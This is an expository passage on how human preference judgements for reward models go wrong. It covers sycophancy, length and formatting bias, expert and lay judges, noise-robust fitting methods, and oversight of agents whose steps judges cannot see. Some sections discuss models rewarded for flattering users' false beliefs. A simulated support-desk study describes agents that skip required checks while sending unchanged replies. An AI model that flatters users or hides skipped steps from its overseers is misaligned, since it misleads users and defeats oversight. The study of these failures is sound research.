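Developers can also look for biases in comparisons they already have. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. The paper studies *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers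 then fitted a statistical model to predict the judges' choices from these features.

The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of the judges' choices, though not always the strongest. Judges also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size is small in one comparison, but it is in the same direction every time, and a reward model may exaggerate it.

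The 2023 analysis did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did, using an AI judge to assess whether the user's claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. On a test of 299 answers, the AI judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose judges come from five countries.

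Much of this preference was harmless, because it appeared when users made valid claims. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. I read these results as evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. Some groups of judges do reward it on some kinds of request, and developers can find out which by checking their own data in the same way. The three datasets also differ in their topics and models, so the judges may not fully explain the differences in results.

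The largest recent measurement of the effects of length and formatting comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in presentation between the two answers, to avoid mistaking a model's general quality for an effect of its style.

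In an analysis of formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for length and vocabulary as well reduced the figure to 11%. Greater length raised the odds by 8.3%, and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%. If two answers are otherwise equal, an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

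These are associations, and a longer answer may win because it covers more. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, found no sign that it measured ability better than the original, and recommend publishing both rankings. Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that judges preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive, which also suggests that length is partly a sign of quality.

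The cleanest test of whether formatting sways judges changes only the formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which two people compared formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, but with 60 verdicts the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so they may have had no preference. Developers could repeat this test cheaply with their own judges.

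### Whether experts choose better

Specialists can spot errors that crowd workers miss, but they may still choose an answer for reasons other than accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who compared medical answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could check whether the clinicians had chosen the answers they considered safer.

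In a substantial share of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher on safety than the rejected one. A group of features that the researchers call "surface" explained slightly more of the variation in choices than the scores for accuracy and harmlessness did.

A doctor who finds two answers equally safe can reasonably prefer the clearer one, but the study still counts that comparison as one in which the choice carried no safety signal. The surface group also includes the clinicians' marks for completeness, and leaving out a warning can make a medical answer dangerous. The results therefore don't establish that doctors choose answers by appearance. They do show that developers can't treat a doctor's overall preference as a judgment of safety. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest preference score, although clinicians gave it a failing mark for harmlessness in 18% of their ratings. The models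 did not all answer the same cases, so that figure is weak evidence of how it compares with the others.

Experts also disagree with one another. *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on a medical model that uses clinical audio, describes a test in which six physicians compared the model's answers with those of other models. On the 18 comparisons that all six assessed, the two senior physicians agreed 52.9% of the time and the junior ones 59.8%. All six made the same choice on only four of the 18. These results show that one physician's choice is a poor guide to another's, but 18 comparisons are too few to show that seniority matters.

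How much experts agree depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored 60 emotional-support conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.80 on a factor labelled "Soothe", 0.69 on "Reframe" and 0.40 on "Endorse". In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 clinical cases that tested their values. Some pairs of physicians made the same decision in 38% of cases and others in 82%, and their disagreements reflect different priorities rather than differences in skill.

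Clearer instructions can help when experts interpret the task differently. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, paid specialists $250 an hour and had three of them judge each example. After the instructions were revised, partly to tell the specialists to concentrate on major errors, the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Some of the gain may have come from ignoring small errors the specialists had disagreed about. That is sensible if the errors are harmless, but it doesn't mean the specialists became more accurate.

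Paying specialists $250 an hour for 50,000 five-minute comparisons would cost just over $1 million, or three times that if three specialists judged each one. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.30 to rate a pair of answers, so 50,000 pairs would cost £15,000 at that rate. None of these studies trained one reward model on experts' choices and another on lay judges' choices between the same outputs, so they don't show whether the extra money buys a better reward model. The recent studies are also nearly all about medicine. For programming, Hosking and colleagues cite an older result from Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

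Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to pay specialists where tests show that lay judges miss serious errors, and to use cheaper judges for tone and clarity. Specialists can also write the criteria that other judges apply, which takes far less of their time.

### Users as judges of their own requests

A company with millions of users can collect comparisons almost for free by occasionally showing someone two answers and asking which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users understand their own requests best. Someone who asks for a shorter cover letter knows what the job is and what they want to emphasise, while a hired judge has to guess.

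However, users have no obligation to take care. *compar:IA* (2026), by the team that runs the French website, warns that some users may not read both answers and a model's speed may influence their votes. The company also can't easily insert test questions, because users write the requests.

Cai and Li propose a way round this. The company draws the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. Suppose people who pay attention prefer A's answer a fraction m of the time. A user with attentiveness a, between 0 and 1, then chooses A with probability

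P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + a(m − 1/2).

If m is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time and someone clicking at random chooses it 50% of the time. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness from their past choices and train only on the choices of attentive users. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the resulting models.

The method needs many choices from each user, because after 25 choices the margin of error is still about 20 points, as large as the difference between full attention and none. In its simplest form, it also assumes that m is the same for everyone, so a careful user whose questions happen to suit model B would look careless. If model A writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive. The filter can therefore remove random error but may favour users who share a systematic error.

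Reward models may also become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own requests, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose one person in five believes a particular myth. Someone who states the myth in a request and then judges the answers almost certainly believes it. A stranger has a one-in-five chance of believing it, so is less likely to choose an answer because it confirms their own mistake.

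Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly fit it, since the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was strongest in Chatbot Arena, whose users judge answers to their own requests. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets differ in so many other ways that neither result is conclusive.

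An experiment could test this conjecture. Researchers would collect requests that contain a known false belief, produce one answer that corrects it and one that goes along with it, and show both answers to the person who wrote the request and to several strangers. If the writers chose the agreeable answer more often than the strangers did, the result would directly support the conjecture.

Using strangers as judges would not solve the whole problem. They may prefer a supportive answer out of kindness, as Shapira and colleagues point out, or may not know that the user's belief is false. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions, with five workers judging each pair. One answer explained the mistake, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.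 The persuasive answers were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

In the meantime, developers can ask the person who wrote a request which answer suits their purpose, and ask someone else with the right knowledge to check whether that answer is true.

### Time and reference material

Few studies report how long judges spend on each comparison, but it can often be estimated from the pay. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers and checking both for several kinds of error. The physicians in *MedSonor* spent about an hour and a half on 120 comparisons, or about 45 seconds on each. That may be enough time to form an impression of an answer, but it leaves little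 time to look up a dose.

The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they still missed most of the errors. I suspect this was partly because they were paid per item. Developers who want judges to use a search engine have to pay them for the time it takes.

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, barred their workers from the internet because they wanted to know how non-experts perform without help. That was right for their experiment, but developers collecting training data have little reason to stop a judge from finding out that an answer is false.

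Whether to let judges use AI assistance is a harder choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from a large collection of comparisons, includes instructions for human judges on using both web search and language models. A language model can explain an unfamiliar term or find the relevant regulation in seconds. But if it makes the same errors as the policy, it may lead judges to accept errors they should catch, and judges who all use the same model will make the same mistakes. Developers should at least record when judges use AI assistance, to compare error rates with and without it.

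More time with a model may also make formatting matter less. In the French data, the association between bold text and votes was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users choose whether to continue a conversation. Those who stay longer may already be more careful readers.

### Ties and "cannot tell"

Calling two answers equal is different from being unable to tell which is better, which mostly reflects the judge rather than the answers. The physicians in *MedSonor* could report either, and they declared 12 of their 720 judgements impossible to make. Like Christiano and colleagues, *MedSonor* left those out and split each tie evenly between the two answers.

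Discarding ties also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 judges compare two answers, and 36 prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A's share is 56% and the gap shrinks to 0.24. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties from the French votes, following earlier studies, so their percentages apply only to cases where users had a preference.

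Forcing a choice is worse when the judge lacks the knowledge to make one. Such a judge may pick whichever answer is longer or sounds more confident, rather than guess at random. A "cannot tell" button keeps some of these choices out of the data and shows developers which requests need a specialist.

But judges can also use the button to avoid work. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) let six medical experts discard questions that were unclear or invalid, a narrower option that is harder to abuse. Developers can also ask judges for a reason or send the discarded item to a second judge. If the second judge has no difficulty with it, the first may have discarded it to save time.

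### One overall choice or separate marks

An overall choice is quick and lets judges weigh considerations that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show how they weighed them. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers for overall ratings and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Comparing the two showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of what the request said lowered it much less.

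Separate marks for each quality make the weighting visible, but judges find it hard to keep the marks independent. In one experiment, researchers secretly included some answers that belonged to a different request. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though an irrelevant answer can be true and consistent. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then lowered its other marks too.

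Another problem with asking the same people for both kinds of judgement is that marking errors can change their overall ratings. Crowd workers who marked errors first gave ratings that tracked the errors more closely than those of people who gave only a rating. Developers who want accuracy to count for more could have judges mark errors first. To learn what judges prefer without that step, they need a separate group that gives only ratings. Marking errors also cost twice as much per pair as giving an overall rating.

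Developers then have to decide what to do when the marks conflict with the choice. Elhassan and colleagues reverse a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician gave the rejected answer a higher mark for accuracy or harmlessness. This works when one answer is better on both. If one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful, the rule as stated would reverse the choice whichever answer the clinician preferred. Developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in safety, and with separate marks they can at least do so openly.

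### Pay and hidden checks

Developers usually look for careless judges by mixing in items with known answers. The Polish exam project gave each expert 15 such items in a set of 200. If each item has two possible answers, a judge who answers at random has less than a 2% chance of getting 12 or more of the 15 right, while a judge who is right 90% of the time has a 94% chance. Fifteen items are enough to catch random clicking, but not to measure a judge's accuracy precisely.

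People can pass such a check and still be poor judges. The workers recruited by Hosking and colleagues rated answers taken from other requests lower than genuine ones more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But workers from the same marketplace missed most of the factual errors. Developers have to include confident answers that are wrong to find out whether confidence misleads judges.

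Known answers are also hard to find when people can reasonably prefer different things. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to check judges in that situation: comparing their choices with an expert's, and showing them the same pair again later. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A careful judge and a careful expert, each following their own taste, agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the judge guesses at random. Reliably telling a careful judge from a guesser would take about 300 such checks. A careful judge with settled tastes should repeat their own choice nearly every time, so a few repeated pairs can expose someone who is guessing.

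Repeating comparisons won't expose a judge who always picks the longer answer, whether out of bias or to save effort, because that judge will be perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues assume that careless judges choose at random, so their analysis doesn't cover this case.

Developers who can measure how careful judges are can tie pay to that measurement. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for judges whose measured quality passes a threshold with pay that rises steadily with quality. They calculate how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how careful every judge is. With n checked items per judge, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the rising scale. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the rising scale, but only to somewhat less than half under the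 bonus. They also prove that the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/n under any other payment scheme. These results are theoretical and assume that judges respond to pay by taking more care rather than by learning to pass the checks.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged stress changes what judges prefer. Someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If colleagues under the same strain shifted in the same direction, the usual checks on agreement between judges would miss the change. They make predictions and propose an audit but report no measurements, so this remains a hypothesis. Public datasets rarely record workloads, breaks or previous assignments, but a company that keeps such records could test the idea by giving judges the same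 pairs before and after a long spell of distressing work.

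## Fitting a reward model to judgements that contain errors

Better pay and hidden checks reduce the number of bad comparisons but never eliminate them, so developers have to fit the reward model to data that contains some. The Bradley-Terry model works well with some kinds of error and badly with others.

### Random errors shrink the scores

Suppose output A is one point better than output B, so that judges mean to choose it 73% of the time. Then suppose that they press the wrong key in a random 20% of comparisons. The share of recorded choices that favour A falls to

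0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639,

or 64%, and the reward model fits a gap of log(0.639 / 0.361), which is 0.57. The gap is too small but A is still ahead, and it would stay ahead at any error rate below 50%. Developers pay for the errors mainly in data, because they need about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure of the order.

If they know the error rate, they can also undo the shrinkage. Write q for the recorded share and ε for the rate of flipped choices. The share without errors is then

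p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which turns 64% back into 73%. Christiano and colleagues corrected for random answers in much the same way.

Random errors do more damage when they affect one quality more than another. Suppose a correct answer deserves two points more than a wrong one, and a friendly answer one point more than a curt one. Judges always notice the tone, but in 60% of comparisons they can't tell which answer is correct and pick at random. On pairs that differ only in correctness, they choose the correct answer 65% of the time, so the fitted gap for correctness is 0.63 instead of 2, while the gap for tone is still 1. A reward model that adds the two together scores a friendly wrong answer 0.37 points higher than a curt correct one, even though the judges had no bias towards wrong answers.

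### Systematic errors survive any amount of data

Suppose judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one 60% of the time. The fitted reward model then scores the wrong answer log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.4 either way, so developers can barely tell which answer the judges favour. After 10,000 comparisons, it is about 0.04, so developers can be almost certain which answer the judges favour, but the model still ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

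The correction for random errors makes this worse because it treats some of the votes for the correct answer as slips. If developers assume that 20% of choices are slips, the formula raises 60% to 67%, and the gap grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

Developers rarely know the error rate, which also differs from judge to judge. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's error rate without reference labels. Their method starts with a guess at either the right answers or the error rates, then repeatedly uses each to estimate the other.

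Developers usually start with the majority vote on each comparison as a first guess at the correct answer. They score each judge by how often the judge matches these answers, then work out the answers again, giving more weight to judges who scored well. A vote from a judge who is right with probability η multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by η / (1 − η), which is 9 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If one 90% judge picks A and two 60% judges pick B, the odds on A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, even though B won the vote. The developers then rescore the judges against the new answers and repeat the two steps until the scores and answers stop changing.

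Counting votes is impossible when only one person has judged each pair, as in many datasets. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy in training as the second opinion. Let p be the probability, according to the current policy, that the output the judge chose really is the better one. The probability that the judge's choice is correct is then

w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).

If p is 0.2, a choice by a judge with η = 0.9 is still probably right (w = 0.69), but w is only 0.27 for the same choice by a judge with η = 0.6. Training counts the comparison as a vote of weight w for the output the judge chose and 1 − w for the other. The judge's new η is the average w of all their choices. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that starts with badly mistaken preferences could give high confidence to wrong choices.

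Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, stay closer to Dawid and Skene and use several votes on each pair. For each judge, they estimate a three-by-three table that gives the probability of answering "A", "tie" or "B" for each of the three possible true answers. The table can reveal a judge who says "tie" to avoid committing themselves, which a single reliability figure would not show. The researchers then discard pairs that are probably ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable judges agree. When their scaling coefficient is 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a pair on which equally reliable judges split three to two has a weight of 0.51.

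Both groups tested their methods on human comparisons from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,500 pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which doesn't record who gave each rating, so they treated a rating's position in the list as if it identified the judge. The table gives the percentage of wins, adjusted for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The baseline is ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO).

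| Study | Source of comparisons | Trained model | DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Judges not identified, treated as one | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Judges not identified, treated as one | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Cao and colleagues | MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Cao and colleagues | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |
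| Huang and colleagues | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 28.8 | 31.8 |

Huang and colleagues' approach improved scores in 32 of 36 comparisons across two models, two tests and three training methods. Most of the benefit came from working out the likely true preferences, and weighting pairs by agreement did little on its own.

The seven-point gain in the first row depends on starting every judge's reliability at 0.9, as Cao and colleagues did. When they started it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. That experiment also had only one "judge", so the method can't have learned which judges to trust, and the gain must have come from treating choices that were implausible under the policy as possible errors.

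Neither study shows that the trained models are right more often in cases people get wrong. An AI judge decided which model won, and it may share the human judges' bias towards a confident tone. Cao and colleagues did find that their reliability estimates closely tracked known error rates. However, they created those errors by adding random noise to a dataset, and they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct.

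### Judges who are consistently wrong

A judge who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that somebody knows to reverse their choices. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this into the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge k a trust value α:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ( α_k × (r(A) − r(B)) ).

The reward model follows the judge's choices when α is positive, gives them almost no weight when α is near zero, and reverses them when α is negative. The method learns α and the scores together, and it works even if no two judges see the same pair.

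Hosseini and colleagues tested the method only with simulated judges. In one simulated robot task, three of the four judges were reliable and one always favoured the worse behaviour. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with their method, but almost never with a standard method that gave all four judges equal weight.

Reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so the data fit three reliable judges and one saboteur exactly as well as three saboteurs and one reliable judge. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every judge, which lets the larger group set the direction. They call their method "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". The learned scores pointed the right way in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one saboteur, but in none with one reliable judge and three saboteurs.

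### When most judges share the error

Judges who deliberately answer wrongly are rarely a majority, but a majority that makes the same honest mistake has a similar effect. Suppose eight lay judges and two doctors compare 100 pairs of medical answers. On 70 pairs, everyone picks the better answer. On the other 30, the worse answer is more fluent, and the lay judges pick it while the doctors pick the better one. A method that starts from the majority vote scores the lay judges at 100% and the doctors at 70%, when their true accuracies are 70% and 100%. It then gives the lay judges even more weight in the next round.

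Developers could use reference labels to measure the true error rates, but the method might still fail. Suppose they learn that the lay judges are right 70% of the time and cautiously put the doctors at 95%. On a pair where the two groups disagree, the eight lay judges contribute odds of (0.7 / 0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, for the fluent answer, and the two doctors contribute odds of (0.95 / 0.05)², or 361 to 1, against it. The fluent answer still wins by more than 2 to 1, because the calculation counts one mistake shared by eight people as eight independent pieces of evidence.

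The 70% figure also averages over two kinds of pair. The lay judges are right about all of the ordinary pairs and none of the misleading ones, and developers need to know how reliable a judge is on each comparison.

### Reliability on a particular comparison

*Reliability-aware preference learning* is an attempt to use that information. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a judge's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, and Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan developed the approach under its present name in 2025. A simple version multiplies the gap between two scores by a reliability ρ, which is 1 for a comparison the judge can assess properly and close to 0 for one where they are nearly guessing:

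P(judge prefers A to B) = σ( ρ × (r(A) − r(B)) ).

Suppose judges choose the answer with the correct dose 55% of the time. The ordinary model fits a reward gap of 0.2. If the developers know that judges are close to guessing on doses and set ρ to 0.1, the fitted gap is 2. Comparisons of tone keep a ρ of 1, so correctness regains its proper weight relative to tone. In a test where judges were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

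Developers could estimate ρ by testing judges on similar comparisons with reference labels, but they also have to check which answers the errors favour. If judges prefer the fluent wrong answer 60% of the time and ρ is 0.1, the reward gap in favour of that answer grows from 0.41 to 4.1. The formula treats low reliability as near-random guessing, so a positive ρ can enlarge the gap but cannot reverse it.

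When developers know the direction of an error, they can model the bias separately. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term to the reward for an attribute that the developers name in advance, such as length, and estimates how strongly it sways each judge. The developers then remove the average effect. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, suppose the correct answer is one point better, but judges give the wrong one 1.41 points for fluency. Removing those 1.41 points leaves the correct answer one point ahead.

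The comparisons can't show how much of a preference for length is bias, so developers have to decide how much of that preference to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length made reward models worse at predicting preferences overall. On requests where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Reward models tend to rely on several surface features that often occur together, and according to the paper, a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence.

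Other recent methods try to use the data to identify doubtful comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues let the chance of a flipped choice depend on the pair being compared. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* criticises existing methods for often assuming the same kind of noise everywhere, and relaxes the requirement that a reward model fit every outlying comparison. This makes sense when the outliers are mistakes, but among the ten medical judges, the outliers would be the doctors' choices on the 30 misleading pairs.

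### Errors the reward model adds

Some of the bias towards surface features doesn't come from the judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper, found that reward models rely on such features more than people do.

A reward model could learn to prefer longer answers even from perfect judges. Suppose the judges always choose the correct answer, and the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that detects length but not correctness will score longer answers log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 points, higher. Hiring better judges would not help, because these judges made no mistakes. The developers would need more pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one, or a reward model that is better at recognising correct answers.

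### Disagreement that is not error

All the methods that estimate reliability treat a judge who often disagrees with the others as a poor judge. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked why judges disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets Huang and colleagues used. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, judges disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

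The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, often assigning several to one pair. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one model answered in 356 words and the other in 53. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements. Told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other printed a command prompt, and the user could have wanted either. Factual mistakes and other faults in the answers played a part in only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

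These percentages depend on the researchers' guesses about why the judges chose as they did, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. A judge who likes a long answer may also have been fooled by it. But the results undermine the assumption, common in work on noisy labels, that an inconsistent label is a corrupted one. Even a careful judge who prefers short answers will get a low reliability score from the Dawid-Skene method if the other judges prefer long ones. Huang and colleagues say they mean only to combine the votes into a coherent signal, not to impose one objectively correct answer, but careful judges in the minority still lose influence.

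Ordinary reward models obscure disagreement between judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority choices in MultiPref and found that it favoured one answer about as strongly when judges disagreed as when they agreed. Even on pairs that most judges had called a tie, it gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of being preferred on average, compared with 79% on pairs with clear agreement. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 58% and 67%, but did not make the model much better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

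A single score can also produce a ranking that most judges would reject. Suppose 60% of people like short answers best, then medium ones, then long ones. The other 40% like medium answers best, then long, then short. Most people prefer short to medium, but if judges compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for medium, 1.24 for short and 0 for long. Medium comes first because it beats long every time, while short beats each of the others only 60% of the time. Without long answers in the data, short would have led medium by 0.41.

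*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for differences between judges that the data doesn't record. It shows that when such differences exist, ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Medium may be a reasonable compromise in this example, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never decided to compromise, and they can't tell from the scores that there were two groups.

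Both papers propose giving each output a range of scores instead of a single number, with a wide range indicating that people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved the detection of disputed pairs by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers can then decide how the system should handle requests that lead to such disagreement, for example by asking the user what they want. A wide range doesn't show whether the judges want different things or some of them are mistaken.

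### Separating values from mistakes

That last question cannot be answered from the choices alone, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper studies the general problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. Any explanation of behaviour combines a reward function, which describes what the person wants, with a *planner*, which describes how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

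A judge who chooses a fluent wrong answer may want correct answers and be misled by fluency, or may want fluent answers and choose perfectly. They could also want the opposite of what they choose and consistently fail to get it, or have no preferences and act out of habit. All four explanations predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into behaviour, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

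The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this favours the wrong ones. A realistic account of a person has to describe both their values and the ways they fall short of them. An account in which the person wants exactly what they do needs only a description of their behaviour and one short extra instruction. Reversing both the values and the planner in the realistic account also gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about the same length. Hosseini and colleagues found the same problem in their model, where reversing every score and the trust placed in every judge left the predictions unchanged.

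The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the preceding proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires assumptions that observation alone can't supply, which they call *normative assumptions*, but they don't claim that the task is hopeless.

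Everyone who trains a reward model already makes an assumption about how people err. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, which rules out perverse explanations of people's judgements but makes systematic errors look like values. Other researchers have made more detailed assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and estimated them together with the person's preferences. This works for biases that someone has thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a broader source of assumptions in the fact that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

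*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* interprets feedback using an assumed model of what judges believe about the system's behavior. If a judge approves of an output because they wrongly think the system ran the tests, developers can use this model to attribute the approval to the tests rather than to the output. The paper identifies when the judge's values would still be ambiguous. This ambiguity matters most when judges lack information about what the system did. The paper also tries to reduce the need for an exact model of judges' beliefs.

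Developers can also collect different data by telling a judge that the fluent answer gives the wrong dose and asking them to choose again. If the judge switches, the developers can treat the first choice as a mistake. This too rests on a normative assumption, that people's informed choices are a better guide to what they want than their first ones. The definition of true quality already includes this assumption. Few people would dispute it for a wrong dose, but it is harder to accept when the judge changes their mind about a matter of taste, or because of an unchecked explanation from an AI system.

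## When judges see only part of what the system did

A judge can reconsider an error, such as a wrong dose, only if they see it. Judges don't see most of the work done by *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a command line or a web browser. After hours of searches, edits and failed commands, the judge may see only a short report.

Hiring an expert doesn't help if the judge can't see evidence of the fault. Suppose a customer support agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, then sends the same reply it would have sent after checking. An expert who sees only the reply can't tell that the check was skipped. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* distinguishes this lack of access to what happened from a lack of capacity to assess it, as when judges are shown a proof they can't follow. Better judges can help when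 the problem is capacity, but a lack of access can only be addressed by giving judges more evidence.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated such a support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. An AI judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But in all 151 pairs available for comparison, it gave the faulty run and the correct original the same verdict, so the faults had no effect on its judgment. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. That perfect score comes from one small model in an artificial setting and may not carry over to real work. But any judge that sees only the request and the reply will be unable to distinguish these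 faulty runs from correct ones, because it sees the same text for both.

### What judges reward when they have to guess

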